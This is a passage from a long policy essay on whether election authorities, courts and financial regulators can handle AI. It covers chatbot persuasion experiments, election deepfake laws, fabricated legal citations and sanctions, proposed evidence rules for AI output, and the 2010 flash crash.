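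In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' support for candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects on opposition voters were about 10 points, perhaps because Americans already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris.

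*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, which included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions on British policy, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
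|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

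AI's lead came mostly from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than the coached debaters. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so its influence extends beyond what people report in surveys.

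### From an experiment to an election result

An effect found in an experiment can disappear in a campaign, because researchers pay their participants, while voters can close a campaign's chat window. Effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A rise in agreement doesn't necessarily change a vote either, since someone who moves from 20 to 30 on the agreement scale still disagrees.

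Reach matters as much as persuasiveness. Suppose that 5 million people vote in a state and 2 per cent of them talk to a campaign's chatbot. If 3 per cent of those people switch candidates, and 40 per cent of the switchers stay with their new choice until election day, the campaign gains 1,200 votes and the margin changes by 2,400. That could decide a very close race, but the other side can use the same tools and win some of those voters back. The 3 per cent figure may also be too high. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact has, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election.

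The midterm ads also lacked conversation, which seems to be what makes AI most persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A 30-second video can't answer a viewer's objections. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects the next wave of AI ads to target individuals based on their online behaviour. Tailoring produced only small gains in the experiments, which is a reason to doubt that such targeting will help much, although the researchers tested tailoring in chats, not videos.

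The Standard cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary. Only 1 per cent considered AI their most credible source. Even so, a small slant or error in a popular general-purpose chatbot could reach many more voters than a campaign's own bot. Political groups are already trying to influence chatbots' answers. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a platform that tracks models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them.

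### The robocall and the limits of federal authority

Federal regulators can act quickly on fabricated media when an existing law covers it. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. On 8 February, the FCC announced that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. The FCC was able to act within 18 days because Congress had already restricted artificial voices, and the agency only had to decide that the term included cloned ones.

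Punishing the people responsible was harder. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million under a separate rule on misleading caller ID, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. That month, the Supreme Court held that trial judges in private lawsuits don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. The FCC's ruling on cloned voices also covers only phone calls, not a video on X.

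The FEC had a less useful law, which bans candidates and their agents from falsely claiming to speak or act for an opponent. In 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen asked the commission to write a rule applying this ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" to deepfakes, synthetic videos or recordings of people doing or saying things they never did. In September 2024 the commission declined and instead issued an interpretation that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses. But a deepfake in an attack ad that names its sponsor may not break the ban, and this part of the law doesn't cover independent groups.

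The Federal Election Commission needs four commissioners to make rules or open investigations. It lost that quorum at the end of April 2025, after Trump had fired one member and others had left, and did not regain it that year. The midterm campaigns were already under way, but the commission could not have opened an investigation into even a clear violation.

Broadcasters can't do the commission's job either, because federal law forbids them to censor a candidate's own ads. They may, however, refuse ads from outside groups. In Congress, bills to ban knowingly misleading AI videos and recordings of federal candidates have not got past committee. MeriTalk's *AI Is Both a Threat and a Tool for Election Security* reports that another bill, on technical standards for labelling AI content, has cleared a House committee but would neither ban deepfakes nor require campaigns to disclose them.

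### State deepfake laws and free speech

By June 2026, more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media that apply to political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide. The most common requirement is a label. Other laws ban some deepfakes, often only during a set period before an election. WSHU's *A Connecticut report shows uptick in AI campaign ads nationally* (2026) reports that New York passed such a ban, but a similar bill in Connecticut did not become law.

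Some of these laws don't cover federal races. Wisconsin restricts deepfakes in political messages but has a loophole for candidates for federal office, according to Truthout's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads*. Representative Derrick Van Orden posted AI videos of his Democratic challenger, Rebecca Cooke. In a letter demanding that he stop, she could only accuse him of violating "the spirit of the law", and he continued to make AI videos.

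California's stricter laws failed in court. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a political satirist, posted a fake campaign ad in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris mocked her own candidacy. Governor Newsom signed new restrictions on 17 September, and Kohls sued. One law, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content, generally in the 120 days before an election, and let recipients sue. Another, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such content.

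In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, 15 days after Newsom had signed it, calling the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck it down under the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The case did not concern California's separate requirement that campaign committees label AI-altered ads.

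American courts protect political speech most strongly. A state that restricts it because of its content must normally show that it has a compelling reason and is using the least restrictive means. Protecting elections may be a compelling reason, but California could have tried faster rebuttals or a narrower law. Falsity alone doesn't justify a restriction, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the First Amendment protects some lies. Satire makes such laws even harder to draft. AB 2839 exempted labeled parody, but the required label was so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

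States have more power to punish lies about how to vote. In a 2018 case, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that they may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A deepfake that gives the wrong election date therefore has much weaker protection than one that makes a candidate look foolish. Candidates can also sue for defamation, but they must prove that the creator knew a damaging claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and the case can easily outlast the campaign.

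### European rules and Romania's annulled vote

The European Union puts more responsibility on platforms and advertisers. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. An EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires ads to carry labels showing who paid for them and restricts the use of personal data to target voters. It also bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with a lighter duty for obvious satire.

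These rules favor transparency over bans, but they can still reduce political speech. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU because of the advertising regulation. This removed a channel for deceptive ads, but also one of the cheapest ways for a little-known candidate to reach voters. The rules also work less well on posts from ordinary-looking accounts, because regulators first have to discover that somebody paid for the posts.

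Romania's 2024 presidential election shows what can happen when officials discover a hidden campaign late. On 24 November Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had trailed far behind in polls, won the first round with about 23 per cent of the vote. The government then declassified intelligence documents describing a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok, although he had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off, when Romanians abroad had already begun to vote.

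The Romanian court cited the opaque use of digital technology and artificial intelligence, but the public evidence concerned networks of accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendation system much more than fabricated media. Nobody established how many of the more than nine million votes the campaign had changed. The court therefore had the authority to cancel a national election but not enough technical evidence to show the public why it had to. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

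The authorities later barred Georgescu from the new election, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. Some Romanians thought the court had saved the election from manipulation, while others thought it had cancelled a result it disliked. The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok on 17 December 2024, 11 days after the annulment. An earlier inquiry could have produced evidence that both sides might have accepted.

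### What election officials could see in 2026

American election officials had less federal help in 2026 than in 2024. The Trump administration had defunded a centre where election offices shared information about threats. A military and intelligence task force had helped protect every federal election since 2018, but Salon's *The next election could be less secure* (2026) found no public sign by mid-May that it was active. The administration also closed offices at the FBI and under the director of national intelligence that tracked foreign influence. It argued that such work restricted free speech, according to El Financiero's *Elecciones intermedias en EU* (2026).

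Distrust made the remaining cooperation harder. In January 2026 FBI agents seized ballots from the 2020 election in Fulton County, Georgia, while Trump was still falsely claiming that his opponents had stolen it. A week later the FBI sent state officials a routine invitation to discuss election security. *States' mistrust of Trump's fraud crusade could hinder fight against foreign influence* (Lyngaas and Perez, 2026) reports that some federal officials feared suspicion of such offers would give foreign intelligence services an advantage. A state official who doubts the FBI's motives may ignore an accurate warning about a deepfake.

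DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that by October, sources were describing weaker federal cooperation with states and industry, just as AI made it easier for foreign operatives to spread deceptive messages. John Cohen of the Center for Internet Security was more optimistic, telling CBN News' *Security Expert* (2026) that police, emergency managers and election officials now planned together in nearly every jurisdiction. That planning helps with a bomb threat at a polling place, but a county clerk still can't trace a network of fake accounts to another country.

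Outside researchers supplied some of the missing knowledge. The Brennan Center for Justice, a voting rights group at New York University, tested popular AI tools before the midterms. Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that chatbots generally pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but the tools also regularly produced text, images and videos that someone could use to undermine confidence in elections. A product could therefore do well on a test of factual answers and still be useful to propagandists. Tests like these show what a tool will produce on request, but they don't measure how many people make such requests.

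### The companies' election centres

OpenAI and Anthropic can stop an influence campaign while someone is still planning it, which no American election authority can do. On 29 October, five days before the election, OpenAI opened an operations centre in San Francisco and a smaller one in Washington. Staff examined ChatGPT prompts that software had flagged as possible attempts to create false election material. Anthropic set up its first election "war room", with analysts in San Francisco, New York and Washington.

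The OpenAI and Anthropic employees who decide which requests about an election are deceptive answer to their companies, and a user they block has no public body to appeal to. They also read political material that users may have thought was private. Senior figures at both companies fund rival political committees, so a losing candidate could plausibly question their neutrality. The companies could answer that a government office reading people's political prompts would be far worse, and most Americans would probably agree.

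Companies can also close voluntary centres. Meta opened a war room for the 2018 midterms, but it and other platforms later cut the teams that policed election falsehoods, under pressure from Republicans who accused them of censorship. A law could require companies to publish how many election-related campaigns they stopped, which rules they applied and how often they made mistakes, and outside auditors could check the figures. This could make the arrangement easier to trust without giving the government control over content. Even then, the centres would see only their own companies' products, not open models that propagandists run on their own computers.

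### The search for harm after the election

The candidates who used the ads don't seem to have gained much from them. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) notes that many of the Republicans supported by AI ads lost, including Paxton. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought that absurd ads failed to connect with voters. But the strategists were judging the ads' effect without measuring it. Democrats did well almost everywhere in November, so some of these Republicans would have lost whatever ads they ran, and a few might have lost by more without the AI ads.

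Reviews of earlier elections also found little sign of decisive harm. The Alan Turing Institute identified only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and found no evidence that they affected the results. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of 78 cases of AI use in elections worldwide involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Both reviews relied on content that somebody had noticed, which leaves out private messages and chatbot conversations.

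The lack of known foreign interference in 2026 is less reassuring because the federal offices that tracked foreign influence had closed, which made the government less likely to discover a successful campaign. In October, El Financiero's sources said that Russia, China and Iran were running online influence campaigns, but that there was no evidence of foreign attacks on election infrastructure.

Fabricated media can also do harm even if nobody believes it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told The Straits Times (*AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*) that people may start to doubt everything and dismiss real recordings as fakes. Politicians could exploit this doubt to deny real scandals, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Politicians who falsely called a scandal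 misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before convincing fake videos were common, so voters may now be more likely to believe such denials.

Worry about deepfakes is easier to document than their effects. In a survey by the University of California, San Diego, 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. The figure was 66 per cent among Republicans and 58 per cent among Democrats. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads, so the concern isn't limited to the party the ads attacked. To test whether it is justified, researchers could show AI ads in some randomly chosen areas and conventional ads in others, then compare the votes. Campaigns would have to agree to this before an election, and platforms would have to share records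 of who saw which ads.

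## Whether courts can handle AI-written filings and AI evidence

Courts start from a stronger position than election authorities because a judge controls what enters a case, can question the lawyer who filed it and can punish that lawyer without waiting for a new statute. This makes courts a good test of the claim that existing law can deal with AI, at least for written filings. Evidence that AI has produced or faked is harder to handle, because a judge may have to decide whether to trust a system that nobody in the courtroom can explain.

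### A database of fabricated citations

Language models sometimes invent court cases or attach invented quotations to real ones, errors known as hallucinations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions about them in April 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his worldwide total at 712 at the end of that year. The total had reached about 1,870 by August 2026 and 2,334 by late November, when Robert (2026) profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. About two thirds of the cases are American. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025.

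Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, normally includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. An entry can record a warning as well as a fine, so the total doesn't show how many lawyers were punished. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database on 12 October and found that people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59 per cent. Lawyers accounted for 587, with the yearly count rising from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 so far.

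The entries seem fairly accurate. Stanford CIS (2025) checked 117 American entries tagged as involving legal professionals against the court orders and had to discard only three.

The count depends on detection as well as on how many errors people make. A case is recorded only if someone, usually the opposing lawyer or a judge's clerk, looks up the citation and the judge then writes about it. If AI users filed 30 per cent fewer fake citations but the share that courts caught and discussed doubled, the database would record 40 per cent more cases. In England and Wales, where the authorities publish no figures, Guardian journalists found at least 25 cases from 2026, according to GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами*. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a tracker for the whole United Kingdom had reached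 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

The latest worldwide figures are falling. Robert gives 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, but part of the fall may be due to recent cases that haven't been added yet. The four figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases in the database from earlier years. It held only about 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin apparently added some 230 older cases after that. The totals for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

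The errors may also be getting harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a federal appeals court that observed in February that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law. Legal Reader describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were citations to cases that don't exist, 26 per cent misrepresented real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. A clerk can tell in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real one to tell whether a lawyer has misdescribed it.

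Charlotin himself doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates one documented American example for every 41,000 cases filed since January 2023. Clio, which sells legal software, acknowledges that this leaves out errors nobody caught. Many of those cases are probably debt claims and evictions that end without a legal brief, so the rate among cases with serious legal argument must be higher.

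Even accurate AI-written filings can burden a court with their length. The president of the Law Society of England and Wales warned that a lawyer using their own judgement might write three pages where an AI tool produces 60 rambling ones, GSMinfo reports. No sanctions database records how long judges spend reading such filings.

### Rule 11 and the Flycatcher case

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe its legal arguments have a proper basis. A judge who suspects a violation can order the signer to explain it and then impose a penalty no greater than needed to deter a repetition. Courts also have inherent power to punish bad faith, such as lying about where a citation came from.

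Judges used these powers in the first prominent case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), imposing a $5,000 penalty after two lawyers stood by court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and submitted fake copies of them. According to Vaquill, the largest sum since then in an American lawyer's case is $110,204, including the other side's legal fees, and the median is $3,000. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months.

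In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal case in New York, Affable Avenue's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed documents with fake citations. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla asked him to account for them, some of his replies contained fake citations too. He had used AI tools to check his citations instead of looking up the cases. In February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial.

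A default judgment is a rare sanction that courts reserve for serious or repeated misconduct. Failla didn't need a new AI law to impose it, so the case is good evidence that judges already have enough authority over filings. But the penalty fell on a client who may not have known how his lawyer worked. The client can sue for malpractice, but that takes time and money. Establishing what Feldman had done also took several rounds of filings, and a busy court can't give every doubtful citation that much attention.

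Fines may not deter lawyers much. Suppose a lawyer saves $1,500 worth of time by not checking a brief, and courts catch one bad brief in 20. A $3,000 fine then costs her an average of $150 per bad brief. Suspension and bad publicity probably frighten lawyers more, but neither will deter someone who believes the citations are real. Buying a specialist product doesn't fully solve the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries.

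People without lawyers are harder still to deter. A court can't suspend them from practice, and many couldn't pay a large fine. They also turn to chatbots because they can't afford a lawyer or a legal database. Courts could help them more cheaply by using software to check the citations and quotations in each filing before a judge reads it. Charlotin has built such a checker. If it worked perfectly, it could catch the invented cases and false quotations that made up 73 per cent of the errors in the analysis above. People would still have to find the cases that a filing misrepresents.

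### Disclosure orders

Several hundred courts and judges have issued their own orders on AI. Some require lawyers to disclose that they used it, some require them to certify that a person checked the citations, and a few restrict its use. A lawyer who practises in several courts may have to follow different rules for the same kind of brief.

Critics argue that these orders haven't reduced errors. Lawyers who don't check their citations may not read a judge's standing order either, and Rule 11 already covers the mistake. The Canadian record gives the critics some support. Canada's Federal Court began requiring litigants to declare AI-generated content at the end of 2023. National Magazine (2026) counts seven Canadian decisions about fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 by 13 April 2026, and argues that no response so far has slowed the growth.

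Disclosure rules may still have helped, because AI use was growing quickly and there might have been even more fake citations without them. A better test would compare courts that adopted an order with similar courts that didn't. Until someone does that, a certificate that the citations exist seems more useful than a statement that a lawyer used AI, because signing it at least reminds the lawyer to check. Judges also learn less from a disclosure each year as AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and word processors. UNC Law Library describes a new state rule that requires checking that citations exist.

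Other courts rely on sanctions. The federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, does not plan to issue AI orders, but one of its judges said in June that lawyers who cite fake cases should expect punishment (Baker Botts, 2026). The committee that drafts the civil rules was due to discuss on 21 October whether to add an AI certificate to Rule 11. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the committee's agenda papers recommended against the idea because judges already have the tools they need.

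### Proposed Rule 707

Suppose facial recognition software matches a blurred image from a shop camera to a police photograph. If an expert presents the match in federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering it to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if the witness is instead a technician who ran the software without knowing how it works, and that nobody can cross-examine the software.

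Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. In August 2025 it published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony when given by a person. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings in January 2026, according to its meeting papers (2026). Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" covered too much. Commentators disagreed about whether courts needed a rule at all. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases, while a few others saw no problem yet and wanted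 to wait.

The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing proposed Rule 707. It argues that Rule 702 already governs machine output that amounts to an expert opinion, so a party can't avoid the rule by presenting the output without an expert. Many judges might accept this reading, which would make a new rule unnecessary. Its weakness is that Rule 702 refers to a "witness" who qualifies as an expert, and software is not a witness. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also called Rule 707 redundant.

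The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours limits on litigation against business, feared that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence, because lawyers who had assumed they needed an expert might read it as permission to do without one. Testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected that Rule 702 is worded for human experts and that judges would have to adapt its terms to algorithms. Separate standards could fit software better, but the same output might then face one test if an expert presented it and another if a technician did.

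On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed with the rule for now, and it reported this to its parent committee, which met in June. It also revised the text. The side offering AI evidence would now have to

- give the other side reasonable notice
- show that the evidence would help the judge or jury and rests on sufficient facts or data
- show that it comes from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case
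- ordinarily call an expert to explain how the system produced it, with other proof allowed only in exceptional circumstances.

In the facial recognition case, a prosecutor would need an expert to explain how often the software makes mistakes with images as blurred as this one. Requiring an expert largely answers the Washington Legal Foundation's argument. It would also raise the cost of using AI evidence, including for a defendant relying on software to prove her innocence.

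The revised rule replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition still covers much ordinary software, such as a navigation app that predicts journey times. Its wording matches a definition that Congress adopted nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared.

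### The autumn conference

The committee held expert panels on its AI proposals in Boston on 15 October. Beforehand, LCJ, a group that represents corporate defence lawyers, had urged it in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* to ask whether the rules were necessary. The panels didn't settle the question. Baker Botts reports that speakers struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, and that the committee appeared split over deepfakes. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

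If the committee revived the proposal by publishing a revised draft in August 2027, the comment period would run into 2028. The draft would then need approval from two more judicial bodies and the Supreme Court, and Congress could still block it. It could take effect on 1 December 2029 at the earliest, more than four years after the first version appeared.

The reliability test could still work in 2029 because it doesn't depend on how capable AI is by then, but the definition is more likely to become outdated.

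### Deepfake evidence

Rule 707 concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, whereas a deepfake is offered as a genuine recording. Under the current Rule 901, the side offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic, such as a witness who says she recognises the speaker's voice. A good voice clone could pass that test by fooling such a witness.

The committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) but has not approved it for publication. The side that objects to a recording would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the usual one. The first step would stop a party from casting doubt on a genuine video just by calling it a deepfake. But a defendant may need a forensic expert to get past that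 step, and many defendants can't afford one.

In a Federal Judicial Center survey cited by Baker Botts, only 15 of 931 judges (1.6 per cent) reported a deepfake challenge, though the survey would not include fakes that went undetected. In September 2025 a California state judge threw out a housing lawsuit after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness, but she could do so only because she noticed something was wrong. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta warned at the October meeting that such fakes could become a challenge for American courts.

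A test for fabricated recordings would also miss some misleading evidence, such as a statement that describes real threats in words that aren't the victim's. According to GSMinfo, a British police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write the personal statement of a woman whose former husband had threatened her and her children with a knife. The officer uploaded a transcript of conversations with her and asked for something emotional that would move the judge.

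### Ontario's proposed rules

Ontario is closer than the American federal courts to adopting rules on AI evidence. Its Civil Rules Committee consulted lawyers in 2025 and has since sent a proposal to the province's attorney general. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that the final text was expected soon after 18 November.

Under the framework, parties who offer AI-generated evidence would disclose the system they used, how its developer trained it and the prompts they gave it. One weakness is that litigants who use a commercial chatbot can hand over their prompts but may know little about how it was trained. The 2025 version also let the other side challenge the evidence as inauthentic. A judge would then exclude it unless the party offering it showed that its value as proof outweighed the risk of unfair prejudice.

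The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued, much like the US Justice Department, that existing rules could cover AI evidence. Lawyers who regularly deal with deepfakes disagreed, and the committee went ahead with its rules. Ontario's rules would apply only to civil cases, while some of the strongest demands for an American rule concern criminal cases. But if Ontario records how often parties use the new procedures and what they cost, American judges could still study actual results instead of predictions.

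### Judges' own use of AI

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that his order named 11 plaintiffs who were not part of the case and two defendants who had not been sued. It also cited a non-existent decision and misquoted the law. Wingate replaced the order and later explained that a law clerk had used an AI tool to draft it. The same month Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out false quotations. Neals said that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission.

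Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges, so the usual remedy for their mistakes is an appeal. Wingate had called the errors in his order "clerical". On 22 October 2026, 15 months after he signed the order, the appeals court reassigned the case to another judge because "an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings", as quoted in Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The court also overturned his later injunction against the law. Dechert also describes an Oklahoma judge who told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that his order cited two cases that don't exist.

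The judiciary's administrative office issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, 11 days after Wingate's order. The guidance lets judges and their staff use AI but tells them to check the results and warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. Individual courts make their own policies. The guidance came quickly because it needed no public comment or vote in Congress, but it has no penalties.

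Many judges now use AI. In a Northwestern University survey published in 2026, about 60 per cent of the 112 federal judges who replied had used an AI tool in their work, and 22 per cent used one weekly or daily. The survey went to 502 judges, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. In an earlier UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors and other court workers in 96 countries, 44 per cent had used AI at work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had given them guidelines or training.

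A judge's mistake threatens a court's legitimacy more than a lawyer's does. Losing parties accept a ruling partly because they believe a judge has considered their arguments, and an order that names imaginary plaintiffs suggests that nobody did. Judges who fine lawyers for unchecked citations will also find it hard to defend a lower standard for themselves. Publishing the AI policy of each judge's chambers would be easy and would let litigants know what to expect.

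### Prudence or delay

The evidence committee had good reasons to pause in May. Most commentators disliked the scope of the published text, and the committee had only just rewritten it. A bad definition in the federal rules could cause years of argument over what counts as AI. In the meantime, judges who share the Justice Department's view of Rule 702 can demand an expert or exclude unreliable output.

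Dropping Rule 707 now would be harder to justify. The committee found that Rule 702 may not cover AI evidence offered without an expert, and civil liberties lawyers say prosecutors are already using such evidence. A defendant can go to prison before an appeals court resolves the question. Publishing the revised draft wouldn't commit the committee to adopting the rule, since Furman reports that it has never treated publication as creating a presumption in favour of a rule. Drafts normally go out for comment in August, so missing August 2027 would mean waiting another full year.

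Waiting is more reasonable for deepfakes, because only 15 judges reported a challenge. But the draft of Rule 901(c) gives courts limited protection while the committee holds it in reserve. If the committee waited until fakes were common to release it, the normal procedure would still take more than two years. Repeating the survey every year would give the committee an earlier warning, especially if it also asked about recordings that judges had doubted but no lawyer had challenged.

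## Whether financial and competition regulators can supervise AI in markets

Financial regulators can demand a firm's records, suspend trading and impose fines on their own initiative, whereas judges mostly wait for someone to bring them a case. Financial regulators also receive trading data every day. Competition authorities can open investigations themselves too, though American ones usually have to persuade a court before they can stop a company's conduct. If any institutions can keep pace with AI, these should, because they have dealt with automated trading for decades.

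### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was briefly down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, before recovering most of the loss within minutes. In a joint report that September, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission described how an investment fund's program had begun selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program matched its sales to 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. After an automatic five-second trading pause, the futures price began to recover, but some shares kept falling and briefly traded for a cent.

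The SEC approved circuit breakers for single stocks on 10 June, five weeks after the crash. If the price of an S&P 500 stock moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, exchanges would pause trading in it for the next five. They could do this quickly because they already had the prices and did not need to know who was selling or why.

Finding that out took much longer, because no regulator had a single record of orders across American markets. The SEC proposed one, the consolidated audit trail, on 26 May 2010. It adopted the rule in July 2012 but didn't approve the exchanges' plan for building the system until November 2016. The first contractor missed its deadlines, and FINRA took over the work in 2019. FINRA is the brokers' self-regulator, which Hassabis later used as his model. Brokers began reporting on 22 June 2020, more than ten years after the crash.

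In the meantime, the authorities had revised their account of the crash. The 2010 report had not mentioned Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, but in April 2015 American prosecutors charged him with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

Circuit breakers were a quick fix, but they caused problems of their own. On 24 August 2015, a newer version halted trading 1,278 times in 471 securities. The halts made it hard to value funds that held the paused shares, and the prices of some of those funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Regulators can therefore limit the damage from automated trading before they understand it, but they need to understand it to choose good limits. Circuit breakers also respond only to sudden movements, so they would never trip if algorithms kept prices slightly too high for years.

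### When similar models sell together

AI could cause another sudden crash if many firms used similar models and the models reacted to bad news in the same way. Suppose that *N* firms each trade an amount that varies with standard deviation σ, and that the correlation between any two firms' trades is ρ. The standard deviation of their combined trades is

σ√(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)ρ)

If 100 firms trade independently and the net trading of each has a standard deviation of σ, their combined net trading has a standard deviation of 10σ, because most of their buying and selling cancels out. If the correlation between each pair of firms is 0.3, the combined figure rises to about 55σ. The market then has to absorb swings more than five times as large, though no firm is taking more risk than before.

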